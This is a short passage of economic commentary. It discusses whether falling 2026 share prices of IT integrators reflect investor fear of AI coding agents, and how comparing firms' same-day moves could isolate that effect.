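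Share prices show that investors took the threat seriously for most of 2026, even while revenue was still growing. They may well be right, because contracts last for years and current revenue partly reflects deals signed earlier. Comparing how different integrators' shares moved on the same day could isolate the effect of AI. If AI agents were the main worry in June, shares in firms that depend on routine coding and maintenance should have fallen further than shares in firms that mostly give advice, whereas higher interest rates or a war would have hurt both.
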